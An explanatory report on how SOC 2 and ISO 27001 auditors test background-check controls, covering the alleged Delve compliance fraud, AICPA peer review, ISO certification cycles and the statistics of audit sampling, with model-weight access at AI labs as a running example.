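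The software doesn't replace the auditor's own work either. The auditor still has to check that the staff list is complete, pick people from it and open their records. In the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), Carl Mayes, the AICPA's vice-president for ethics and firm quality, says some firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" and not applying the professional judgement that the standards require.

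### The allegations against Delve

The most serious public allegations about compliance software concern Delve, a start-up that Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded in 2023. Delve sold software that it said could use AI to make companies compliant in days, and it introduced its clients to audit firms. Investors put $32 million into the company at a $300 million valuation, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights.

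In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former Delve customers, alleged on the newsletter site Substack that Delve fabricated evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and relied on audit firms that signed whatever it sent them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies the allegations.

One allegation is about background checks. The post's author works for a company that had not put its existing employees through Delve's process before the audit period began. According to the author, Delve told the company not to worry and later marked the employees' security training, laptop security and background checks as passed, with identical evidence for each person, although they had completed none of them.

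If this is true, an auditor could have completed every step of the test and found nothing wrong. The staff list would have been complete, and everyone the auditor sampled would have had a record with a passing status. The auditor would have had to look outside the software, for instance at the background-check vendor's records, to discover that there had been no checks. The claim rests on the author's experience, and outsiders can't easily verify it.

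DeepDelver also supports its claim that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions with an analysis of 575 leaked files that Delve had accidentally left open to the public. The group identified 494 of them as SOC 2 reports. Some were drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion, even though the client had not yet filled in a description of its business.

In all 259 Type 2 reports that the analysis counted, the auditor had been unable to test the same four controls, supposedly because the relevant events had not occurred. According to every report, for example, no customer had left during the audit period and no important member of staff had changed role. DeepDelver accepts that 259 companies might conceivably have avoided a security incident, but it is much harder to believe that none of them lost a customer, even if the period was only three months long. Mondaq's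 *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's commentary on the case, warns that a finding of "zero incidents" across hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny.

Corporate Compliance Insights reported that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver's own figure is weaker evidence, because it counts files that contain one particular sentence about security software. Delve says the similarities come from standard industry templates, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a newsletter from the business magazine Inc.

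Shared sentences are normal. CDCK and METR have different auditors, but both of their reports contain a sentence saying that controls can only be as good as "the integrity and ethical values of the people who create, administer, and monitor them". Templates are a good explanation for similar descriptions of company policies, but they don't explain why hundreds of audits would produce the same results, or why an auditor's conclusion would exist before the client had described its business.

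Delve could still argue that the leaked files were only drafts and that the auditors did their own work before signing. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik called the files draft reports and assured them that their audits remained valid. Delve also maintains that independent, licensed audit firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. DeepDelver alleges that the firms signed the drafts without any real checking. Comparing the signed reports with the drafts would largely settle the matter.

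The founders have also attacked the source. In a video released on 3 April, they called the posts the work of "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and part of a smear campaign, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Kaushik said that the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data out of context. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, has removed the company from its programme, though Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Delve has offered its customers a free new audit by an independent firm, but this is sensible whether or not the allegations are true, so it isn't much evidence either way.

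DeepDelver's claims call for caution because the author is anonymous and admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate. But the group published the leaked files, so anyone can check its claims about the text. The evidence seems strong that Delve generated large parts of the draft reports from a template, including parts that auditors are supposed to write. Whether Delve also invented background checks is much less certain. According to Mondaq's commentary, such practices are probably not the norm, but there is no way to tell how widespread they are.

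### How the AICPA polices SOC 2 audits

The AICPA polices audit quality mainly through peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a selection of another firm's engagements. Firms in the programme must have a review every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025).

This method is weak when an audit firm copies its reports, because a copied report can look good by itself and a reviewer will notice the copying only by comparing several reports. In a May 2026 alert, the AICPA warned reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to the Journal of Accountancy, reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly short audit, may now need to pick several engagements, often about five, led by different partners. They then compare the reports with each other and with those from previous years.

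Reviewers look for identical sample sizes, among other things. A company that hired six people and a company that hired 300 shouldn't normally have the same number of background checks in their samples. If they do, the auditor may not have tailored the sample to either company. If a reviewer finds that a firm gave its clients identical risk assessments, samples and tests and did not follow the professional standards, the engagements count as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed work.

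The AICPA also planned to have its staff contact the leaders of upcoming reviews from June 2026 and offer help with choosing engagements. In some cases a specialist also checks the reviewer's work. The Journal of Accountancy attributes the changes to "recent feedback" and doesn't connect them to Delve. Its reading list for reviewers includes a 1 February article about promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports, so the AICPA was already worried before DeepDelver's exposé appeared in March.

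These changes should make copied reports riskier for the firms that sign them, but they will work slowly. A firm reviewed in the spring of 2026 may not have another review until 2029, and it can sign many reports in the meantime. The changes also do nothing about price. DeepDelver says that Delve first quoted its company 15,000 dollars for SOC 2, then came down to 6,000 with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break into a system) included. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only 30 dollars an hour and left nothing for an auditor. A client can spot a suspiciously low price before it signs, but its customers usually never learn what the audit cost.

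Customers can check the audit firm itself, because some peer review records are public. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, collected 24,041 of these records and identified 261 firms that carry out SOC 2 audits. (Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which competes with Delve.) Looking up the firm that signed a report takes a few minutes, and a missing record is a reason to ask questions. A good record from before the summer of 2026 is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the reviewer may have read only one of the firm's SOC 2 files.

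## How an ISO 27001 auditor tests the screening control

An ISO 27001 auditor checks screening as one part of a company's management system, and may return to it several times in three years. The rules for these audits are in ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard for certifiers. ISO revised it in 2024, and according to TÜV NORD CERT, a German certification body, every audit that begins after 31 March 2026 must follow the new edition. Watkins (2024), who co-edited the standard, reports in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* that the requirements for conducting audits are largely the same as in the 2015 edition.

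ISO charges for the current text, but the first edition, from 2007, is free to read as the Indian national standard *IS/ISO/IEC 27006* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2010). ISO has since revised it substantially, so its details are no longer binding, but it describes the whole process step by step.

### The three-year cycle

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents, including the Statement of Applicability, to understand the system and plan stage 2. The auditor reviews screening only through these documents at this stage. If the Statement lists A.6.1 as applied but the company has no written screening procedure, it can write one before stage 2.

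In stage 2, the auditor opens personnel files and talks to staff to find out whether the company follows its own policies and whether its system meets ISO 27001. Under the 2007 edition, stage 2 always took place at the company's premises, and a certifier needed its accreditation body's approval if it planned to do more than 30 per cent of the on-site work remotely. Watkins says the 2024 edition allows more remote auditing. Under the transition rules of the International Accreditation Forum, IAF (2024), if a company has few or no physical sites, its certificate must state that it works remotely. Remote auditing probably makes little difference to screening, where the evidence consists of files and conversations.

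After certification, the auditor returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, and the company needs a recertification audit before its three-year certificate expires. The Secure Controls Framework's *What are ISO 27001 surveillance audit requirements?* describes surveillance audits as shorter and focused on a sample of controls, known nonconformities and changes in the organisation. An auditor can therefore leave screening out in a year with few changes, but has an obvious reason to include it if the company has doubled its staff or bought another firm.

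The 2007 edition contains a chart of how long audits should take. For a company with 100 employees, it works out roughly as follows:

| Audit | Where screening can come up | Auditor days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stages 1 and 2 | Statement of Applicability and screening policy, then personnel files and interviews | 12 |
| Yearly surveillance | Only if the auditor picks it, something has changed or the last audit found a problem | About 4 a year |
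| Recertification | Files of people who have joined since the last look, and repeat checks on existing staff | About 8 |

Certifiers adjust these figures for complexity and risk. Audit time grows slowly with company size, so a company with 1,000 employees starts from 18.5 days for the initial audit. At least 70 per cent of that, about 13 days, should normally be on site. If the auditors split those 13 days equally between the 93 reference controls and the management system, each control would get a little over half an hour. Screening might get more than its share at an AI lab, but an auditor is unlikely to spend a week on it.

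The 2007 edition advises certifiers to review all of the company's chosen controls during stage 2, and again during surveillance or recertification. Watkins similarly says certifiers consider the effectiveness of controls across the audits in the cycle. Under either account, certifiers don't have to check every control on every visit. A customer who reads a certificate in its third year can't tell when an auditor last opened a personnel file, and it may have been nearly three years ago.

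### From the risk assessment to the personnel file

The auditor starts with the company's risk assessment and works from there to employees' files. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the certifier must make the company show that its threat analysis is relevant to and adequate for its operations, but the company decides how to judge which risks are significant. If an AI lab's risk assessment treated model weights as the most sensitive asset but never mentioned theft by an employee, the auditor would have good reason to challenge it. If the lab does rate such theft as a significant risk, it has to manage that risk within its security management system.

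The auditor next compares the Statement of Applicability with the risk assessment to see whether the chosen controls match the risks. A company could be certified even if none of its necessary controls came from Annex A, according to a note in the 2024 edition of *ISO/IEC 27006-1* quoted on the ISO27001security page. The auditor may therefore be looking at a vetting control that the company designed itself.

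The auditor then reads the screening procedure. A good procedure states which checks the company runs for which jobs, when the results must arrive, who decides what to do about a worrying result and how often the company repeats each check. The 2007 edition advises auditors to use such documents to learn how a control is supposed to work. ISO 27001 auditors therefore rely on the company's wording much as SOC 2 auditors do, but they have already asked what risk the procedure is meant to address. If it prescribes the same checks for a receptionist and an engineer who can copy model weights, the auditor can ask how that is proportional.

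The auditor looks at individual records only after that. The 2007 edition rates direct observation as the best evidence, such as an auditor seeing that a door is locked. Auditors can observe little of the screening itself, because the check usually took place months earlier at a vendor's office. The text classes screening as an organisational control, which auditors can examine through records and interviews, and its specific advice on all the human resources controls is to "sample some HR files". Watkins says the 2024 edition has an updated table that suggests possible evidence of each control's design and implementation. The table is guidance, so an auditor may use other evidence.

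Confidentiality may keep the auditor from seeing some screening records. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold any records because they are confidential or sensitive, and decide whether it can audit the management system properly without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait. A company could reasonably withhold the results of criminal record searches. But because the decision concerns the management system as a whole, the certifier could let the audit go ahead even if the auditor never sees any screening results.

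### Whose files the auditor opens

ISO's separate guide to auditing management systems, ISO 19011, describes two ways to take a sample. The auditor can pick cases by a method based on probability (statistical sampling) or by using knowledge of the company and its risks (judgement-based sampling). ISO 19011 warns that an auditor who samples by judgement can't put a statistical figure on the uncertainty of the findings.

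Choosing files by judgement has an advantage when testing screening. Suppose an auditor at an AI lab with 2,000 employees has time for five files. The auditor could ask for an engineer who administers the storage where the weights are kept, a contractor, someone who moved into a sensitive job from another team, a founder's former colleague and the most recent hire. A careless company is most likely to have skipped something for people like these, and a random draw would probably miss most of them. But if all five files are in order, that is weak evidence about the other 1,995 people, except to the extent that the five were the most likely to have problems.

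The Bureau of Indian Standards text has detailed rules for sampling a company's sites but no comparable rules for sampling people. Auditors must visit a representative number of sites, choose some of them at random, account for differences in local law, and cover every site with significant risks before certification. These rules could still affect screening, because a lab with offices in San Francisco and London can't run the same checks in both, and an auditor would learn little about hiring in London from San Francisco files alone.

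ISO and the IEC also publish ISO/IEC 27008, a guide to assessing individual controls. It could help an auditor who wants to examine screening closely, but it's optional, and ISO doesn't list it even in the bibliography of the 2024 rules for certifiers.

### What a thorough auditor would ask

The most demanding published advice on auditing this control is in the *People Controls* chapter of Bridget Kenyon's handbook *ISO 27001 Controls*. The chapter advises the auditor to collect evidence that the company applies its screening procedures consistently, including to contractors, temporary staff and other outsiders with access, and that the procedures contain "appropriate verification checks". It refers the auditor to ISO 27002 for the list of items a company should cover.

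Kenyon wants more than proof that a check took place. The company shouldn't rely on CVs, letters of recommendation or certificates supplied by the candidate unless someone has independently verified them. If the company followed something up, for instance by phoning a referee, the auditor should look for a record of the conversation. A file with a degree certificate and two letters of recommendation could therefore fail, because the candidate may have supplied all three.

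The auditor should also interview managers and recruiters to find out whether they know they are responsible for evaluating the checks on their staff. A company may have a completed check for every employee while managers assume that HR reads the results and HR assumes that managers do. The files would not show this, but the auditor can discover it by asking managers and HR what happened the last time a check turned something up.

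For jobs with access to sensitive information, Kenyon strongly advises companies to verify what a candidate did in similar posts. This would be valuable at an AI lab, where someone's last job may have involved handling another lab's weights. But it is hard to do because, as Kenyon points out, some employers will confirm only the dates of employment and the job title. An auditor should probably accept that limit if the company asked for more, recorded the refusal and questioned any gaps in the candidate's employment.

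Certifiers don't have to follow any of this. The handbook's first chapter, *Scope of This Guide*, describes the handbook as help for organisations preparing for certification. The handbook shows what a conscientious auditor could ask under the current wording of A.6.1, but it isn't evidence of what auditors usually ask.

### What consultants say auditors ask for

Consultants and software vendors who sell audit preparation publish accounts of what to expect. They have seen many audits, but they have an interest in making the audit seem both demanding and easy to pass with their help.

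High Table's *ISO 27001 Annex A 6.1 Screening Explained*, by the consultant Stuart Barker, predicts that the auditor will ask for the record of the last person the company hired, and whether it verified that person's references and identity before the start date. It says the auditor will also ask what happens when somebody fails a check and who makes the final decision, and will often ask for screening results for a random sample of permanent staff and contractors, which the company may usually redact. Hicomply's *ISO 27001 Annex A 6.1*, a software vendor's guide, lists as audit evidence the screening policy, the reasons for checking some roles more than others, anonymised records, proof of consent, onboarding checklists and agreements with outside screening firms. Like Kenyon, it mentions interviews with managers, but only as a possibility.

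If these accounts are right, a typical audit is much less thorough than the one Kenyon describes. How much less may depend on what the company redacts. If it blacks out the findings but leaves the headings, the auditor can still see which searches were run, on whom and when. If it sends a page with only a name, a date and the word "clear", the auditor knows no more than a SOC 2 auditor who has seen the vendor's status page.

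The question about failed checks is useful, and a SOC 2 auditor might not ask it. High Table says companies often assume that nobody will fail. If a company has no plan, a manager who badly needs the new engineer may end up deciding alone, on the engineer's first morning, whether a fraud conviction matters.

High Table also recommends that AI companies run credit checks and search for conflicting directorships when screening executives and senior AI researchers, and that they re-verify the professional credentials of people in high-risk roles every two or three years. The credit checks and directorship searches could reveal money troubles or divided loyalties, where the law allows them. Verifying the same degree every three years seems close to useless, since the risk that grows over time is a change in a trusted person's circumstances. These are one consultant's ideas, and neither ISO nor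 the certifiers require them. The page also wrongly describes screening as mandatory for certification, since some companies can exclude the control.

Barker calls ISO 27002's advice on late checks "pretty harsh" and tells companies to use judgement. Hicomply says auditors look for consistency, proportionality and governance, "not perfection". These remarks suggest that practitioners expect auditors to tolerate an occasional late check if the company noticed and responded sensibly.

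### Major and minor nonconformities

Auditors don't always record a screening nonconformity against A.6.1. Because companies choose their own controls, the company may instead have broken ISO 27001's requirement to carry out its risk treatment plan. Auditors grade the nonconformity using definitions in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. It is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise.

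Suppose a company's procedure requires two references and an identity check before a person's first day. The auditor opens ten files, and nine are complete. The tenth has only one reference, because the other referee never replied and nobody followed up. The company's internal audit had found a similar lapse the year before, and HR had dealt with it. The auditor would almost certainly grade this as a minor nonconformity, since the system broadly works and the company can correct its own mistakes.

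Suppose the same company promises to repeat criminal record searches every two years for everyone who administers its customers' data. The auditor asks for the repeat searches and learns that none were ever done. Nobody was responsible for ordering them, and the company's internal auditors reported the control as working because they had checked only new employees. The auditor would have good grounds for a major nonconformity, because the company had never carried out part of the control and its internal audit had missed the failure. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also add up to a major one if they point to a systematic failure.

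Many cases fall between these two, and auditors could reasonably disagree about them. A single late check on a graphic designer is clearly minor, but one on the only engineer with full access to an AI lab's weights is harder to classify, because the control is meant to keep unscreened people out of such roles. The auditor may also record an "opportunity for improvement", a suggestion that the company is free to ignore. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids auditors to record a nonconformity this way, but some are probably tempted to, because the client pays them.

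Before issuing a first certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but it only has to accept the company's plan for correcting a minor one. A company can therefore receive its first certificate with a known gap in its screening. If an auditor finds a problem later in the cycle, the company and the certifier agree on a deadline for fixing it, which should reflect how serious the problem is. According to the 2007 edition, if the company misses the deadline, the certifier must suspend or withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope.

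### What reaches the customer

The auditor's report contains much of what a worried customer would want to know. Under the 2007 edition, it must describe each nonconformity with the evidence for it, and it should include information about the samples. The report goes to the certification body, where someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. That person should not normally overrule an auditor who recommended against certification, and must document the reasons if they do.

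None of this appears on the certificate. A company with ten perfect files and a company with an open nonconformity about missing references get certificates with the same wording. The public learns about a serious failure only if the certificate is suspended, withdrawn or reduced in scope, which a company avoids by correcting a major nonconformity on time.

A Type 2 SOC 2 report would list failures like these as exceptions, where customers would see them. ISO 27001 auditors have a much better basis for objecting to shallow checks than SOC 2 auditors, who have only a broad criterion to appeal to. An ISO 27001 auditor can point to the word "proportional" in A.6.1 and ask how the company's checks are proportional to the risks in its own risk assessment. If an AI lab rates theft of its weights as a severe risk but buys the cheapest available background search on the people who could steal them,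 the auditor can record a nonconformity without having a view on which search the lab should have bought.

It is less clear whether auditors use this power. ISO27001security, in its commentary on *ISO/IEC 27006-1*, says that certification auditors have "only a passing interest" in a company's risks and controls, enough to confirm that the management system is operating. That seems too dismissive, given the advice to review every chosen control and judge whether it is effective. But half an hour per control leaves little time to argue about proportionality, and auditors may also lack the background to do so. The 2007 edition required four years of practical experience in information technology, at least two of them in security, and expected only general knowledge of how HR departments work. The 2024 edition dropped the fixed number of years, according to *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC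 27006-1:2024* from INAB, the Irish accreditation body, and leaves certifiers to judge competence in other ways.

Privacy may help the audit by removing one reason to word controls loosely. Under ISO 27001, a company can write a strict screening procedure, fall short of it once or twice and correct the lapses without customers finding out. But customers won't give the company credit for a strict procedure unless the company shows it to them.

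## What a sample without failures proves

If an auditor opens 25 hiring files at a company and finds a completed background check in each, that is good evidence that the company doesn't routinely skip checks, but poor evidence that it has never skipped one. A company could have a low rate of missed checks and still have hired someone unchecked. Basic probability shows how much weaker the evidence is that no check was ever missed, and the reasoning is the same for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits.

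### The rate of missed checks

Suppose the company skips the check for a fraction p of the people it hires. The chance that a randomly picked file is in order is then 1 − p. If the company hires a lot of people, the chance that n such files are all in order is very close to (1 − p)^n. When p is one in ten, one file has a 90 per cent chance of being in order, but the chance that 25 files are all in order is only 7 per cent.

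A clean sample therefore makes a high rate of missed checks hard to believe. To put a number on "high", statisticians look for the rate at which a clean sample would turn up just 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 files this gives 11.3 per cent, and for 60 files 4.9 per cent. The same figures appear in the AICPA's table for evaluating samples, which the textbook publisher McGraw Hill reprints as *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in your head.

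This figure is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were higher than 11.3 per cent, a random sample of 25 would contain no failures less than one time in twenty. The bound isn't a best guess at the rate, and a customer with other reasons to trust the company would sensibly guess much lower. But the 25 files alone can't rule out that the company skips screening for one hire in ten.

Small samples prove much less. Ten clean files cannot rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent, and five cannot rule out 45 per cent. An ISO 27001 auditor who has time for only five randomly chosen files could find nothing wrong at a company that fails to check two people in every five.

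### One unchecked person

The formula above assumes a very large number of hires. When the number is known, an exact version is available. If a company hired N people, K of them are unchecked and the auditor opens n files at random, the chance of finding at least one unchecked person is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of different ways to choose b things from a.

Take a company that hired 1,000 people and failed to check 10 of them, and an auditor who samples 25. The first file the auditor opens is one of 1,000, of which 990 are in order. If it is in order, 989 of the remaining 999 are too, and so on down to the 25th file, when 966 of the remaining 976 are in order. The chance that all 25 are in order is

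(990/1,000) × (989/999) × … × (966/976) = 0.775

So the auditor has about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten, and will most likely report no exceptions. The auditor would need to open 258 files to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

If only one person is unchecked, the formula reduces to n/N. A sample of 25 files from 1,000 then has a 2.5 per cent chance of including that person's file, and the auditor would need to open 950 of them for 95 per cent confidence.

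The table gives the chance of finding at least one unchecked person among 1,000 hires.

| Unchecked people | 25 files | 60 files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 6% |
| 10 | 22% | 46% |
| 50 | 73% | 96% |
| 100 | 93% | Over 99% |

### How many files auditors open

The AICPA doesn't fix a sample size. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, the opening chapter of the AICPA's 2017 sampling guide, defines sampling as examining a part of the population that the auditor expects to represent the whole, and so to give "a reasonable basis for conclusions". Whether a sample is representative depends on how the auditor chose it, not on its size. The size depends on the factors that Schellman weighs, including the tolerable rate (the share of failures an auditor could accept).

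The best evidence on the values that auditors use comes from financial audits. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of sampling experts at the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms. Five of the six firms gave figures. They typically planned for no failures and accepted tolerable rates of 5 to 10 per cent, mostly with 90 to 95 per cent confidence. These settings produce samples of 22 to 59. One firm sometimes went as low as 60 per cent confidence, at which nine files would be enough for a tolerable rate of 10 per cent. Guidance from the US housing department's inspector general, HUD OIG (2011), also treats a rate of 5 to 10 per cent as tolerable.

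So an auditor can follow normal practice and test only 22 files. If a company skips 2 per cent of its checks, those 22 files would probably all be in order.

Firms that do SOC 2 work publish similar sample sizes for large populations. Linford & Co, an American audit firm, gives the example of an auditor testing whether all 389 employees of a company attended security training. The auditor starts with a sample of 25 people. If one of them missed the training, the sample grows to 40, and if a second person missed it, to 60. If the auditor finds a third, the test ends and the auditor concludes that the control isn't working.

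The steps follow from the AICPA's tables. No failures in 25, one in 40 and two in 60 all put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 9 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, according to the figures that McGraw Hill reprints. Because the auditor expands the sample only after finding a failure, a bad control gets extra chances to pass, so the real confidence is somewhat lower than 90 per cent. An expert at one of the firms in the survey said the firm typically doesn't expand its samples, because the auditors would probably find more failures.

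The *SOC 2 Type 2 population and sampling guide*, which the compliance software company Strike Graph wrote for its customers, gives sample sizes of 60 for a high-risk control and 45 for a moderate-risk one when the population is larger than 365. For a control that operates 25 times a year, the sizes are five and three. If an auditor applied the high-risk size to a company's 25 hires and found five clean files, up to ten of the 25 could still be unscreened under the exact formula.

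KirkpatrickPrice, another audit firm, samples 10 to 30 per cent of a population and never fewer than three items, so it might open ten files at a company that hired 100 people. If all ten are clean, the auditor can rule out 25 or more unchecked people among the 100 at 95 per cent confidence, but not 24. A percentage rule gives the smallest samples to the companies with the fewest hires, and these samples prove the least. The upper bound on the share of people left unchecked depends mostly on the number of files, so 25 clean files from 1,000 hires give almost the same bound as 25 from 100,000.

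An older edition of the AICPA's guide illustrates how auditors might use such bounds. An auditor might tolerate a failure rate of 2 to 7 per cent when planning to rely substantially on a control, and 6 to 12 per cent when planning to rely on it moderately. By that standard, 25 clean files support only moderate reliance on a company's background checks, while 60 support substantial reliance.

A customer usually can't apply the yardstick, because the report may leave out the numbers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the US, has older guidance on its website about reports on service companies. Under that guidance, auditors should state whether they tested a sample or every item, but they don't have to state the population size. Schellman's entry on CDCK's background checks fits that pattern.

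### Samples chosen by judgement

All these calculations assume that the auditor picks files at random, and auditors often don't. Many use haphazard selection, which means picking items without a random number generator but also without any conscious reason for including or omitting them. For example, an auditor might run a finger down the list of hires and stop here and there.

The AICPA's older guide accepts haphazard selection, but this method can't support a confidence level, and neither can the judgement-based sampling in ISO 19011. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed haphazard selection for tests of controls, and only one of the five required a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues also cite evidence that auditors may struggle to choose unbiased samples without a random method.

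Linford & Co also lists block sampling, in which the auditor takes a run of neighbouring items, such as the five most recent. Five consecutive hires could all have joined in a month when HR was fully staffed, so testing them would not show whether checks were missed in the summer, when the one person who orders them was away. The AICPA's older guide warns that a sample of a few blocks is generally inadequate.

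Schellman sometimes chooses samples by judgement, and it doesn't attach a confidence level to any test. If a reader calculates an upper bound on the failure rate from such a sample, the result is the bound that a random sample of the same size would have supported. No auditor has attested to that bound, but it is still a fair benchmark, because auditing standards require a sample chosen by judgement to be about as large as a well-designed statistical one.

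The true strength of the evidence could be greater if the auditor looked where gaps were most likely, or smaller if the auditor picked the names that were easiest to find. Software for calculating sample sizes doesn't remove this problem. The *Thematic review* of audit sampling by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, points out that auditors need judgement to use such software, for example in assessing how risky an area is.

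### People who are not on the list

Auditors can draw conclusions only about the population they sampled. The AICPA's older guide illustrates this with a company that is supposed to bill its customers for everything it ships. An auditor who samples the bills will never find a shipment that nobody billed, so the auditor has to start from the list of shipments. Similarly, an auditor who started from a vendor's list of completed background checks would never find a person who hadn't been checked.

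Starting from a list of new hires is much better, and the auditor has ways to test whether the company has exported it properly. Companies often find this hard. Moschella, in *SOC 2 Challenges*, counts producing complete populations among the two biggest difficulties that most of his firm's clients face in these audits. But even a perfect list of new hires leaves out people who may have access to sensitive systems:

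- Staff hired before the audit period, who make up 850 of the 1,000 employees at a company that hired 150 during the year.
- Contractors. Strike Graph treats contractors and employees as separate lists, and if the company has worded its control for employees only, the auditor has little reason to ask for the other list.
- Secondees, who work at the company while another employer, such as a consultancy or a university, continues to pay them. They don't appear on the payroll, so comparing the list with payroll won't reveal them. Each employer may also assume that the other did the check.
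- People who joined when the company bought their employer. HR software may keep their original start date, in which case an export filtered by date leaves them out although they are on the payroll.
- Staff who moved into a sensitive role. A transfer isn't a hire, so the only check on file may be the one the company thought sufficient for a junior support job six years ago.

If HR exports a list of current staff on the last day, the list also leaves out people who joined and left during the period. Someone who came to steal something might well be among them.

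Checking more files doesn't help with any of these people. An auditor could check the file of every new hire at a lab and find nothing wrong without learning whether a contractor who administers the servers was screened. ISO 27001 requires screening of all personnel on an ongoing basis, so its auditors have a reason to ask about most of these groups. A SOC 2 auditor is mostly limited to the people the company's control covers.

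### Where the case for sampling stops

Auditors sample 25 files to detect a control that fails routinely, and sampling does this well. It isn't meant to find one person. If the company in the example had failed to check 100 of its 1,000 hires, the auditor would have had a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Opening 950 files to find a single lapse would cost far more and, for most companies, achieve very little.

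A missed check also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. According to the AICPA's older guide, a payment made without the required approval may still be proper. Likewise, most people a company forgot to check are honest and would have passed. And auditors don't rely on samples alone.

I think this defence is right for most audit work, because the damage from small errors in a set of accounts usually stays small, and a low failure rate means little total damage.

 

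That reasoning fails when one person can do all the damage. An AI lab that fails to screen one employee in a thousand has an excellent control by auditing standards, but that employee could copy the lab's model weights, and having screened the other 999 would not reduce the loss. Unscreened people may also differ from typical applicants, since someone with something to hide has a reason to look for a way in that avoids the check.

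When a few items matter much more than the rest, auditors examine all of those items and either sample the others or skip them. In an example from the AICPA's 2017 chapter, a company bought $2 million of equipment, of which five purchases made up $1.6 million and 400 small ones made up the rest. The auditor might examine all five large purchases and then decide whether the 400 need a sample.

An auditor could treat access to model weights the same way. If 40 of a lab's 1,000 employees and contractors can copy the weights, the auditor could check all 40 files, which is fewer than the 60 that Strike Graph gives for a high-risk control. That would leave no sampling uncertainty about the people whose screening matters most. To get a reliable list of who has access, the auditor would have to take it from the systems that store the weights instead of from HR. That list would also include the contractors,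 secondees and transferred staff whom a list of new hires leaves out. Neither the SOC 2 criteria nor ISO 27001 requires an auditor to do this.

### Testing every record

Compliance software can compare every employee with the background-check vendor's records, which removes one part of the problem. Under the AICPA's definition, examining every item isn't sampling, so the upper bounds no longer apply. If the software correctly matches 1,000 people with 1,000 completed checks, none of them went unchecked. The comparison can also include people who joined years before the audit period.

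The remaining risk is that the test itself is wrong. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, separates sampling risk from nonsampling risk, which covers every other way an auditor can reach a wrong conclusion. An auditor may test every item and still miss a problem because the test was unsuitable or the evidence was bad.

In *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools*, Pierce (2022), an auditor at Linford & Co., describes several ways this can happen. If the connection between the software and another system breaks, the auditor may be looking at old data. If the company never connected the right system, the auditor may be reviewing evidence about the wrong one. Some software also gives auditors spreadsheets that anyone could edit after the export. A contractor whose name is only in a manager's email won't produce a warning either, since the software can't compare a person it has no record of.

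Automation might even lead an auditor to look at fewer files. The AICPA's chapter explains that computers process information consistently unless somebody changes the program, so one test of an automated control may be enough if the company also manages changes to its systems well. Strike Graph tells its customers that an automated control typically needs only one sample, however high the risk. A single sample makes sense for the step in which software matches a name to a status, but not for the check itself, which depends on somebody ordering it for the right person. An auditor who treated the whole process as automated could test one file instead of 60.

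Auditors have also worried that full testing could lead customers to expect too much of an audit. *100% testing vs. sampling* (1998), a letter in the Journal of Accountancy, raised this objection when audit software was making full testing practical. The worry is understandable, since an auditor who has examined everyone has less of an excuse for missing someone. But customers can reasonably expect an auditor not to miss any of the few people who can copy a lab's weights. Pierce suggests that auditors may need to go to the source system when a control is higher risk, which for 40 people would mean opening 40 records on the vendor's own website.

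## The difference between a completed check and a sound one

An auditor who opened the records of all 40 people with access to a lab's model weights could be fairly sure that 40 background checks had taken place, but the checks might still be worthless. A vendor can search the wrong country's courts or look up the wrong person, and the record will still show a date and the word "complete".

### Six questions about one hire

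Suppose a company hires an engineer. A customer who wants to know whether the company vetted her properly needs the answers to six questions:

1. Did a background check take place?
2. Did it finish before she got access to anything sensitive?
3. Did it cover the right sources, in every country where she has lived or worked?
4. Was the result accurate?
5. If the result was adverse, meaning that it contained something worrying, did somebody act on it?
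6. Is the result still valid?

The table shows which of these the two audits normally answer, for the people whose files the auditor examines.

| Question | SOC 2, Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did it take place? | Yes | Yes |
| Before access began? | Only if the company's control sets a deadline | Usually, because A.6.1 requires checks before a person joins |
| Right sources and countries? | Rarely | Sometimes, if the auditor asks how the checks are proportional |
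| Accurate? | No | No |
| Adverse result acted on? | Only if the control covers the decision | Sometimes, if the auditor asks about a past case |
| Still valid? | Only if the control includes repeat checks | Partly, because A.6.1 requires ongoing checks but sets no interval |

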